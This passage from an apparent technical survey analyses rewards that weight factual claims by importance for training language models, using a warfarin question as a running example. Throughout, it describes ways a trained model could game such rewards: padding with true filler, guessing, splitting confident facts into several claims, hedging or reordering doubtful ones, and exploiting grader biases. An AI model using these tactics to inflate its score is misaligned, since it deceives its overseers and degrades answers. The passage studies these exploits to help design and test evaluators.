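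Developers often train models on a score of this kind, using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The usual reward is weighted recall of that list. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward doesn't penalise redundant, unnecessary or false content unless a criterion specifically covers it.

A common remedy is to combine recall with precision in a harmonic mean, as Ning and colleagues do. This reduces the gain from padding but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the warfarin answer covers 30% of the weight on a longer reference list. Its weighted precision is 0.375, so the harmonic mean is 0.33. Adding the twelve filler claims leaves recall at 0.3 but raises precision to 0.64 and the harmonic mean to 0.41. With recall at 0.3, even perfect precision would raise the harmonic mean only to 0.46, so padding produces more than half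 of the possible gain.

The harmonic mean also encourages guessing. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a program that labels documents, if its probabilities are accurate, maximises F1 by including every label with a probability of at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. A program that cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones maximises F1 by including them all.

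The result carries over to weighted claims. Let T be the total weight of the answer's true claims and L the weight of the list, and suppose every true claim matches a listed fact. Then P = T/W, R = T/L and

F = 2T / (W + L)

Adding a claim that matches a listed fact if it is true changes the expected score by

w(2q − F) / (W + L + w)

Adding the claim raises the expected score if q is above F/2, whatever the claim's weight. A model that scores 0.33 therefore gains from any such claim with at least a 17% chance of being true, while one that scores 0.9 needs 45%. This means a model can gain from less likely guesses on topics it knows less about. If β weights recall more heavily, the threshold falls to F/(1 + β²), which is a tenth of F at β = 3.

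Lipton and colleagues saw the same effect in practice with 26,853 labels for medical articles. When a program had no useful information about a rare label, maximising the average F1 score across labels made it assign that label very often.

Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, avoids paying for filler by changing what counts towards precision. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence each. A unit counts only if it is both factually correct and necessary, but every unit stays in the denominator:

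precision = number of necessary and correct units / number of units

The reward is the F-score of precision and weighted recall. Adding an unnecessary unit to an answer with n units lowers its precision P by P/(n + 1), even if the unit is true.

Graders judged necessity less reliably than factual correctness, so Ryu and colleagues use the rubric to support the necessity judgment. The units that help meet a criterion share one credit equally. If two sentences give the same warning, for example, each gets half a credit. The grader then sets a threshold, and units whose total credit falls below it count as unnecessary.

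Suppose each claim in the warfarin answer is a unit, and the rubric has the three facts listed earlier, weighted 4, 3 and 2. With β = 1, the original answer has a precision of 2/4 and scores 0.53. Padding the original answer lowers the score to 0.20. Deleting the dangerous claim instead raises the score from 0.53 to 0.61, and correcting the claim raises it to 0.86.

In Ryu and colleagues' medical test, a judge preferred answers from a model trained on coverage alone over the original model's only 10.6% of the time. It preferred answers from a model trained with FORK 68.0% of the time. However, the formula penalizes useful facts that aren't in the rubric, such as the warning about cold remedies, as much as filler.

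Another option is a plain weighted average of recall and precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weighted sum of recall of a checklist, precision on the checklist's facts, and a term that discourages false claims beyond the checklist. Unlike a harmonic mean, a plain average lets high recall make up for very low precision.

### Gates on vital claims

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A gate can prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 out of 1 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. *CARE* (2026) adds hard constraints to stop models from exploiting the rubric, and sets the reward to zero if a response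 violates any of them.

Suppose the evaluator uses weighted precision and sets the score to zero if any vital claim is false. The warfarin answer then scores zero with or without padding, but deleting the dangerous claim gives it a perfect score. If the evaluator also requires the answer to state the vital claim, deletion scores zero as well. A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores better on average by guessing, because saying nothing would score zero. To discourage both guessing and omission, the evaluator has to score a false vital claim lower than a missing one.

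Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter gate that gives credit only if every claim in the answer is true. If the claims are independent, adding one that is true with probability q multiplies the expected credit by q, so true filler gains nothing and any doubtful claim lowers the expected reward. Sixteen claims that are each 95% reliable have a 44% chance of all being true, while five have a 77% chance. In one of their experiments, a model's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2.

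Wang and colleagues also deduct up to 0.2 points from answers that lack detail. If a bare answer has a 90% chance of being fully correct, adding detail raises the expected score as long as that chance stays above 70%. The model could therefore add eight claims that are each 97% likely to be true, but only two that are each 90% likely.

A gate that gives every failed answer the same score ignores differences in quality among them. Under group-based training, a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If 5% of answers pass the gate, there is a 44% chance that none pass in a group of 16, the size Ryu and colleagues used, and an 81% chance in a group of 4, the size Liu and Wang used. With a gate, one wrong verdict can also decide the whole score, and graders tend to be least accurate on vital claims.

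A gradual gate can preserve some of the lost information. Dou and colleagues give each answer a task reward and multiply the factuality penalty by a coefficient that rises with that reward. The coefficient is 0.01 when the task reward is 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. They want the model to learn the task before it is penalized heavily for errors.

Because this coefficient rises steeply, an answer with a higher task reward can get a lower total reward. Suppose false claims make up 20% of the claim weight in each of two answers. The answer with a task reward of 0.80 gets a total reward of 0.78, while the one with a task reward of 0.90 receives almost the full penalty and gets 0.72. Around a task reward of 0.85, this reversal occurs when the weighted error share is above 8%. A model whose answers contain many errors could therefore get a higher total reward by doing the task slightly less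 well.

### Caps and length costs

An evaluator can also limit the total weight of the minor claims. Suppose the limit is 1, and the evaluator scales the weights down if their sum exceeds it. In the warfarin answer, the definition and the year already reach the limit, so adding the twelve filler claims leaves weighted precision at 3/8. An answer below the limit can still gain from padding until it gets there. VITAL's precision metric is the extreme case, with a limit of zero.

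A cap also reduces the penalty for errors in minor claims. With fourteen minor claims, each has a weight of 1/14, so a false one lowers the score by less than 0.01. The cap works only if the grader puts claims in the right group, because it doesn't apply to a filler claim labeled as important. Ryu and colleagues describe a similar limit in a reward for video captions. Their reward gives reduced credit to true details missing from the reference and limits how much those details can add to recall.

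A length penalty requires no judgment of importance. The evaluator subtracts a small amount for each word, or for each word beyond an allowance like TREC's. In the weighted precision example, the first filler claim adds 0.037 and the twelfth adds 0.013, so a penalty of 0.04 per added sentence would remove the incentive to pad. But a true sentence about the dose or signs of bleeding is penalised as much as one about the tablet's colour. Qualifications such as "unless your doctor has told you otherwise" also add to the length and may not raise the score, because the extractor often produces no separate claim for them.

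### The formulas compared

The table shows how each formula treats three behaviours. "Guessing" means adding claims that are probably false but would earn credit if true. For formulas that use a reference list, the doubtful claims and guesses are ones that would match an entry on it.

| Formula | Adding true filler | Omitting a doubtful vital claim | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted precision | Pays if the answer contains an error | Pays if q < P, and pays more for a heavier claim | Pays only if q > P |
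| Weighted precision with a cap on minor weight | Pays only until the minor claims reach the cap | Pays if q < P | Pays only if q > P |
| Weighted sum | Always pays | Never pays | Always pays |
| Weighted sum with cost c per claim | Pays only if w > c | Pays if q < c/w | Pays for heavy claims |
| CURE (equal weights, cost of 0.6) | Pays if the answer passes the relevance check | Pays if q < 0.6 | Does not pay |
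| Sum of w(z − t) − c | Pays only if w(1 − t) > c | Pays if q < t + c/w | Pays only if q > t + c/w |
| Weighted recall | No effect | Never pays | Free |
| Harmonic mean of weighted precision and recall | Pays if the answer contains an error | Pays if q < F/2 | Pays if q > F/2 |
| FORK | Lowers the score | Pays if q is low, with a lower threshold for heavier facts | Can pay for heavy facts |
| Zero unless every vital claim is present and true | Depends on the formula behind the gate | Never pays | Free for vital claims |
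| Zero unless every claim is true | No effect | Pays if there is any doubt | Does not pay |

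## Testing the weights before training on them

The formulas for combining claims use the weights without checking them, so a formula meant to penalise filler won't do so if the grader labels the filler as vital. An evaluator can look for such faults before training, using a few hundred stored answers and some hours of human labelling. Once training has started, the model may learn to exploit a fault before anyone notices it.

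### Agreement with people

The evaluator gives the grader and human readers the same list of claims to check whether they agree on which ones are important. At least two people label each claim independently, before seeing the grader's labels. The evaluator then compares the people's labels with each other and with the grader's.

The share of matching labels can mislead, because most claims in an answer are usually not vital. Suppose a person labels 20 of 100 claims vital, and the grader labels 30 vital, including 14 of the person's 20. They agree on those 14 and on 64 others, which makes 78%. A grader that never labelled anything vital would agree with the person on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

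κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, so κ is 0.16/0.38 = 0.42. For the grader that labels nothing vital, κ is 0. In this example, a κ of 0.42 means that the person considers 16 of the grader's 30 vital claims minor. More than half of a vital precision score would depend on those claims, and 6 claims that the person considers vital would not count at all.

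People also disagree with each other, and how much depends on what they are judging. Niwa and colleagues found 96% agreement on whether a claim could stand as an answer to the question, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.92 given how common each label was. TREC assessors had the harder task of deciding what a good definition must include. Lin and Demner-Fushman print the weights for the question about AARP. If all ten assessors called the top nugget vital, these weights imply that two assessors picked at random would agree on 78% of the nuggets, which gives a multi-rater κ of 0.55. Agreement may have been lower on other questions, because the official labels for this one matched the other assessors' votes well.

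Raters can agree much less about importance when they have no specific query to judge it against. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for a summary to answer each of 10 to 21 questions, such as what treatment a trial had tested. The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, but only 0.26 for literature reviews in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. Five astrophysicists rated the importance of a study's broader context 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. One who gave a low rating explained that experts would fill in the context themselves.

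The researchers gave language models the same rating task. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.53, which is above the average of 0.37 between two experts across the four fields. A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if its ratings are close to their consensus and each expert departs from it in a different direction. An evaluator should compare a grader's agreement with people to the agreement between people, because even a perfect grader could not match every reader when readers want different things.

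The same study also inferred importance from what models kept in summaries of 10 to 200 words. This resembles the pyramid method, with a model in place of the human writers. The results hardly changed between runs, but their average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that selected text at random. Physicians, for example, all gave the statistical results of a trial the highest rating, while the models tended to leave them out of shorter summaries. This is a reason to be cautious about schemes such as MAD-Fact's, which treat what models mention as a sign of importance.

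*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and automatic nugget lists. It extends the early results from the TREC 2024 track to 56 questions and 45 sets of answers. For 36 questions, NIST assessors edited lists that GPT-4o had drafted. For the other 20, assessors wrote the lists from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question instead of one. The assessors also labelled the nuggets vital or okay and matched them to the answers. In the automatic version, GPT-4o did all of this.

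| | Edited by people | GPT-4o, same 36 questions | Written by people | GPT-4o, same 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuggets per question | 14.1 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Share labelled vital | 61.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 70.3% |
| Vital nuggets per question (product of the rows above) | 8.6 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 13.1 |

People labelled a smaller share of the nuggets "vital" than GPT-4o did, and their lists were shorter. On the 36 questions, missing one vital nugget therefore lowers recall by about 12 points under the human labels and 8 under GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's larger share may come partly from the procedure, which keeps only the 20 most important nuggets in its lists and so removes mostly "okay" ones.

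The two versions ranked whole systems similarly. On Vital Strict, the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports, Kendall's τ was 0.887 for the edited lists and 0.727 for the lists that people wrote from scratch. If there are no ties, (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs are in opposite order, or about 6% and 14%. Agreement was lower for answers to a single question, where the average τ for the edited lists was 0.490. With no ties, about a quarter of those pairs would be in opposite order.

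Much of this disagreement came from the lists and their labels. When GPT-4o only matched answers to the edited human lists, the average τ for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. But the human and automatic lists contained different facts, and Pradeep and colleagues did not have people and GPT-4o label the same nuggets, so their results can't separate disagreement about which facts to list from disagreement about which ones are vital. The importance labels also did not bring the rankings of systems closer together, since τ was slightly higher, at 0.901 and 0.758, when all nuggets counted equally.

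The lower agreement on lists written from scratch is partly due to the smaller number of questions. On a subset of only 20 questions with edited lists, τ was 0.826. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's drafts may also have anchored the assessors who edited them, the danger Dietz warns about. An evaluator who shows people the grader's labels first may therefore measure how willing they are to accept those labels.

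If people disagree about a claim's importance, averaging their labels can produce a weight that suits no actual reader. A middling weight for the definition of warfarin, for example, suits neither pharmacists nor patients' relatives. Dang and Lin examined this concern for TREC and found that scores from pooled votes correlated highly with scores that preserved a particular user's view, which suggests that pooling is reasonable for comparing systems. For a reward, it is safer to label separately for each audience and check whether switching between the sets of labels changes which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

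### Comparison with equal weights

Even when people agree with the labels, the exact weights may make little difference. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), a classic psychology paper, describes an attempt to predict how highly a university department would rate 111 of its graduate students, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. Predictions using weights fitted by regression correlated 0.38 with the ratings in cross-validation, which fits the weights on some students and tests them on others. Predictions using equal weights correlated 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19, though that comparison covered 23 students.

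Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because they also fit the noise in a small sample. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better on new cases. He argues that people are good at choosing what to look at and knowing whether higher or lower values are better, but bad at combining the information. A blog post with the same title as Dawes's paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, summarizes a later study in which equal weights reduced the average error of nine US election-forecasting models by 4% over ten elections.

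Equal weights work well when the predictors tend to rise and fall together. Imagine that an evaluator checks k facts in every answer, that each fact is right equally often, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The correlation between the weighted total and the equally weighted total is then

r = Σw · √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / √(k · [(1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²])

The table uses the four weights from the warfarin example, 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

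| Correlation between the facts (ρ) | Correlation between the two totals (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.74 |
| −0.2 | 0.53 |

At ρ = 0.8, counting the warning about ibuprofen ten times as much as a date hardly changes the total. Answers from an ordinary model may well have a ρ near this value, because a model that has a lot of information about a drug tends to get both the vital and the minor facts right.

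Training on the score can weaken or remove the correlation between getting the vital fact right and getting the minor facts right. Suppose that, in 100 answers, both are right in 40, both are wrong in 40, only the vital fact is right in 10, and only the minor facts are right in 10, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If the minor facts are easier to learn, training may make them right in all 100 answers while the vital fact is still right in only 50. The minor facts then provide no information about the vital one. Under a word limit, the correlation can become negative, since an answer full of easy facts has less room for the difficult one.

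Padding also violates Dawes's condition that a higher value of each predictor in these models must always predict a better outcome. A first true fact about warfarin may help the patient, but the twelfth fact about tablet colours makes the answer worse, and no choice of positive weights can represent that.

Equal weights can look good enough when the test uses only ordinary answers. The evaluator should add some answers that get the vital claim wrong and the minor claims right, and others with a lot of true filler. VITALERRORS, which has planted errors and omissions, can supply the first kind. The evaluator scores each answer with the proposed weights, with equal weights, and with the proposed weights shuffled among its claims. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one in each pair.

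Only the pairs on which two scores disagree help to choose between them. Suppose the proposed weights match people's choices in 78 of 100 pairs and equal weights match them in 76. If the scores disagree on 12 pairs, the proposed weights are right on 7 of them and equal weights on 5, which is no evidence that the proposed weights help. A split of 22 to 8 on 30 such pairs would be convincing, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The proposed weights should also be tested against the same weights shuffled among the claims, since they add nothing if the shuffled weights do as well.

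Weights can also matter in training without changing any choice between two answers. In the warfarin example, equal and weighted precision put the four versions in the same order, but the distances between them differ:

| Version of the answer | Equal weights | Distance from group average | Proposed weights | Distance from group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
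| Dangerous claim deleted | 1.00 | +0.08 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 1.00 | +0.08 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 0.94 | +0.02 | 0.64 | −0.11 |

With equal weights, group-based training would slightly encourage the padded answer, which still contains the dangerous claim, but with the proposed weights it would discourage that answer. An evaluator who plans to train on the score should count how often the change in weights moves an answer from one side of its group's average to the other.

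The most direct test is to train with each set of weights and compare the results. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that operate software tools. Its reward combines four scores, which measure whether the model chose safe tools, gave them safe inputs, ended with a safe reply, and was helpful. In one version, a language model set the weights separately for each task, and in the other, the weights were fixed. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights, while usefulness scores ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher.

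This result gives limited support for simple weights. Loye and colleagues write that they selected the fixed weights through this same ablation, so the comparison may favour those weights. The weights also apply to four broad qualities, such as tool choice, that recur in every task. The claims in an answer change with each question, so they can't be given fixed weights in the same way.

Removing one of the four scores had a much larger effect than changing the weights. On Qwen3-8B, training without the score for the final reply lowered safety by 12.0 points, and training without the score for tool choice lowered it by 5.7. If the same holds for claims, an evaluator should spend more effort deciding which claims to count than deciding whether a claim deserves a 4 or a 5.

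### Splitting a fact to gain weight

When the grader labels an answer's own claims, the model can influence the weights by how it writes. Suppose the warfarin answer now warns correctly against ibuprofen but names the wrong alternative painkiller. The warning has a weight of 5, the wrong alternative 2, and two other correct claims 0.5 each, so weighted precision is 6/8 = 0.75. The model then splits the warning into three claims: the two drugs are not safe together, the combination can cause serious bleeding, and this patient should avoid ibuprofen. If the grader gives each of these three claims a weight of 5, precision rises to 16/18 = 0.89, although the advice about the alternative is still wrong.

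| Claims used for the warning | Each claim has a weight of 5 | The claims share a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Splitting a false claim has the opposite effect. If the answer to the patient's question is wrong and everything else is right, stating the error as three claims of weight 5 each lowers precision from 3/8 = 0.38 to 3/18 = 0.17. A model trained on this score would therefore learn to split high-confidence facts into several claims and combine doubtful ones into a single claim.

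Subtracting a penalty for each claim doesn't stop splitting from raising the score unless the penalty is large. Under the formula w(z − t) − c, with t = 0.6 and a penalty of c = 0.25, a true claim (z = 1) of weight 5 adds 1.75 to the score. Splitting it into three true claims that each keep the full weight adds 5.25. If the three claims share the original weight, they add only 1.25, which is less than the unsplit claim adds.

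To test for splitting, the evaluator takes perhaps fifty correct vital facts and writes three versions of each, in one, two and three sentences, without adding information. After extraction and labelling, the evaluator adds up the weights of the claims from each version. The total should stay about the same. If the three-sentence version receives nearly three times the weight of the one-sentence version, the grader is assigning weight per claim instead of per fact. The test should include minor facts too, because a grader that handles vital claims well may still give too much total weight to ten small claims about one trivial fact.

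One fix is to group claims that address the same point, give the group a single weight, and divide that weight among its claims. Surprisal weights do this automatically when the parts of a fact are independent.

Grouping creates a new way to hide an error. The original answer falsely says that the drugs are safe together. If it also made two true but harmless remarks about the interaction, and the three claims shared the weight of 5 equally, two thirds of that weight would count as true and precision would rise from 0.38 to 0.79. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the group no credit if any claim in it is false.

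### Claim order, wording and framing

A grader that sees a list of claims may weight them partly by their place in the list. Claim extraction usually preserves the order of the answer, so the model that wrote the answer controls where each claim appears. To test for an order effect, the evaluator shuffles the list several times and compares the weights each claim receives. The evaluator should also repeat the labelling in the original order to measure the variation that occurs without shuffling.

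Repeated ratings can be unstable. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, each model rated the same questions five times, with the list in a new order each time. The average correlation between two runs was 0.20 for OLMo, the least consistent model, and 0.76 for GPT-4o, the most consistent. These figures combine the effect of order with ordinary randomness. If a grader gave the false claim in the warfarin answer a weight of 5 at the top of the list but 3 at the bottom, moving the claim from top to bottom would raise precision from 3/8 = 0.38 to 3/6 = 0.50. The model could get this increase by moving its answer to the last sentence.

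Reward models, which developers train to score whole answers as people would, have similar weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by changing one feature of an answer at a time. Moving the correct option within a list changed results by 2% to 28%. These models score answers and don't label importance, so the effects may differ in size for a grader that does, but an evaluator can test the grader with the same method.

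To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, with short and long correct solutions to the same problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five models chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, chose the long correct solution less often than the short one, and so sometimes preferred a shorter wrong solution. An evaluator therefore can't assume whether a grader will favor longer or shorter answers.

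Expressions of doubt also had a strong effect. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If an importance grader likewise gives uncertain statements less weight, a model can raise its score by hedging vital claims that are likely to be false. Lowering the weight of the dangerous claim from 5 to 3 again raises precision to 0.50. The evaluator should test hedges separately from ordinary rewording, because a hedge changes what a sentence asserts. It can justify a different verdict on whether the claim is true, but it doesn't make the subject less important to the patient.

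Framing tests check whether a grader gives a minor fact more weight when it is worded like an answer. The evaluator rewrites the sentence containing a true filler claim to refer to the patient's question, without making the fact more useful. If the grader then raises the weight of the year ibuprofen went on sale from 0.5 to 5, the precision of the original warfarin answer rises from 3/8 = 0.38 to 7.5/12.5 = 0.60. Labelling short, standalone claims gives some protection because the extractor may drop the added wording, but it may also keep that wording or turn it into an extra claim that the fact is relevant.

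The wording of a question can also influence a grader. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Someone who writes "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" needs the warning against combining the two at least as much as someone who asks neutrally. An evaluator can label the same answer under both versions of the question and check that the warning's weight doesn't drop.

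For all these tests, the largest increase matters more than the average. Suppose ten framings of a filler fact give it a mean weight of 0.9, but one of them gives it 4. The model may well settle on that framing during training, even though the average looks harmless. The evaluator should keep a separate set of rewritten answers for the final check, because it is easy to adjust a prompt until it passes the tests used to revise it.

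Averaging the weights over several list orders and wordings reduces these effects with any grader, but requires more calls to the model. A developer with access to a grader's internal activations can also try Fein and colleagues' method, which finds the direction in those activations that separates, say, long answers from short ones, and removes it before the model computes its score. This reduced the effects of length and hedging in the reward models, and the effect of position in three of them. Average accuracy on a standard test stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%, compared with 70.1% before. The preference for the user's opinion was harder to remove, because the same change also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

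## Training a model on importance-weighted claims

Developers have accounted for importance in training rewards by adding one relevance score for the whole answer, weighting each claim, or rewarding coverage of a checklist. Each method's developers report gains, but an independent reproduction of the relevance-score method found much smaller ones.

### One relevance score for the whole answer

Chen and colleagues' reward, described earlier, is the sum of precision S/(T + 1), a detail term weighted by λ, and a judge's relevance verdict weighted by μ. The last two terms are meant to stop the model from gaining reward with short answers or irrelevant facts. The judge is the original, untrained model, which writes its own answer to the question and decides which of the two answers is better. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

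Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers to 3,000 synthetic questions. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers to each. Across six test sets, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. Their abstract, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same gains.

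Their ablation shows what each term contributes.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
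| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. Adding the detail term instead produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that those answers contained general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question. Their main model therefore uses the relevance term and sets λ to zero, so the only incentive for detail is the 1 in the denominator of the precision term.

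This is the best evidence that a whole-answer score can counteract filler. It is indirect, because the win rate measures general preference and no column gives the number of irrelevant claims.

The relevance term is also small, adding at most 0.1 to the reward when μ = 0.1. Suppose the judge prefers only the corrected, unpadded answer to the warfarin question. That answer scores 4/5 + 0.1 = 0.90, while the padded answer with the dangerous claim scores 15/17 = 0.88. An answer that corrects the error but adds the twelve filler claims scores 16/17 = 0.94, even though the judge rejects it.

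### What the reproduction found

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others, and compared all five using the same base model as Chen and colleagues. They ran FactGRPO twice, first without the relevance term, by mistake, and then with it, so the two runs work as an ablation of that term.

The term made no measurable difference. The two models got the same grade on 80% of items in one set of short questions and 81% in another. Their scores on long answers differed by less than two points. The judge preferred the second model's answers to the base model's about a third of the time, which added 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

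The share of irrelevant claims barely changed either. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Based on their averages, about 10% of the supported claims in biographies were irrelevant in both runs. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions on many subjects, the share was 26% without the term and 25% with it.

They also plotted the reward against the number of filler claims in each biography, and it rose with that number in both runs. Some of the highest-scoring answers in the first run changed the subject. One was a statement that the model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, followed by a description of what garden designers do. Its precision term was 0.93. Another, to a question about a humorist called Shaolin, described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

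The second run's ordinary biographies show why a small relevance term cannot prevent this. They averaged 10.1 supported claims out of 25.4, which gives a precision term of about 10.1/26.4 = 0.38. Winning the judge's comparison would add 0.1, for a total of 0.48, about half the garden-design answer's score. The relevance weight would have to be above 0.55, instead of 0.1, for the ordinary biography to score higher.

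Amatya and colleagues report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one filler claim, and describe this as reward hacking. But the comparison with other models weakens that interpretation. The table shows precision before and after counting only relevant claims as supported. It also shows the share of supported claims that this filter removed, calculated from their averages. FLAME and FactAlign train on precision rankings and F1@100, and KnowRL rewards correct short answers and refusals.

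| Model | Biographies: precision (%) | Filler among supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision (%) | Filler among supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 → 28.3 | 12% | 61.8 → 49.1 | 20% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 → 30.1 | 11% | 62.4 → 47.1 | 25% |
| FLAME | 33.8 → 29.4 | 8% | 62.1 → 50.0 | 20% |
| FactAlign | 34.3 → 28.4 | 11% | 59.8 → 48.4 | 20% |
| KnowRL | 28.1 → 23.7 | 12% | 58.2 → 47.1 | 19% |

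The filter lowers precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that answers at length, including the one with no factuality training. On biographies, FactGRPO lost the least precision, and its 36% was the lowest share among the trained models that answer at length. It wrote somewhat more filler than the rest only on Alpaca-Fact. The reproduction therefore shows that the reward fails to discourage filler, but provides little evidence that training on the reward created it.

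The drops of 4 to 15 points are also upper bounds. In the human audit, among cases where both annotators agreed, the relevance labels were right for 99% of the claims the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the 55% rate held for every model, the true drops would be closer to 2 to 8 points.

FactGRPO had the highest relevance-filtered F1@K on biographies, 0.342 compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. The gain was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

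### How far the reproduction counts against the published gains

The second training run was much smaller than the original. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained each version once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

| | Published | Reproduced (first run) |
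|---|---|---|
| Biographies: precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact: precision (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The model therefore had little chance to learn to exploit the reward, and a full-length run could produce more filler. It could also show a benefit from the relevance term that 400 steps were too few to reveal. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the run used only a tenth of the training budget and is not a test of the method itself.

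However, training length cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap opened before reinforcement learning began. In the original work, the supervised stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%, half of the total gain. Amatya and colleagues used the supervised data that Chen and colleagues released, but in their common benchmark that stage left precision almost unchanged, at 35.3% compared with 35.1%. Differences in the prompts, the graders or the fine-tuning could be responsible.

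Amatya and colleagues contacted Chen and colleagues about discrepancies between the paper and the released material, but had received no answer when they wrote their own paper.

The two studies reached different conclusions about the relevance term, but they measured different things after different amounts of training. The win rate could rise 11 points while the share of irrelevant claims stayed the same, because a judge may prefer an answer for its clarity or completeness. Neither study tested a relevance weight above 0.1.

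### A weight on each claim

A whole-answer score does not identify which claims were irrelevant. The developers of the medical model Baichuan-M3 built the weights into the factuality term instead. *Baichuan-M3* describes the calculation in five steps:

1. A small model splits the answer into claims, and another model searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
2. The system converts the claims and the answer's sentences into vectors, groups claims with similar meanings, and keeps one representative of each group.
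3. Each representative k gets a weight equal to its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the answer:

   w_k = max over sentences j of cos(claim k, sentence j)

4. The factuality term is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, with a minus sign. Here e_k is 1 for such a claim and 0 for a supported one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

   R_fact = −(w₁e₁ + … + w_K e_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + ε)

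5. The full reward adds this penalty to a task reward, after multiplying it by a gate g that depends on the task reward:

   R = R_task + g · R_fact, with g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (R_task − 0.85)))

A rubric sets the task reward, from 0 to 1. The gate is the gradual one described earlier, which spares answers that do the task badly.

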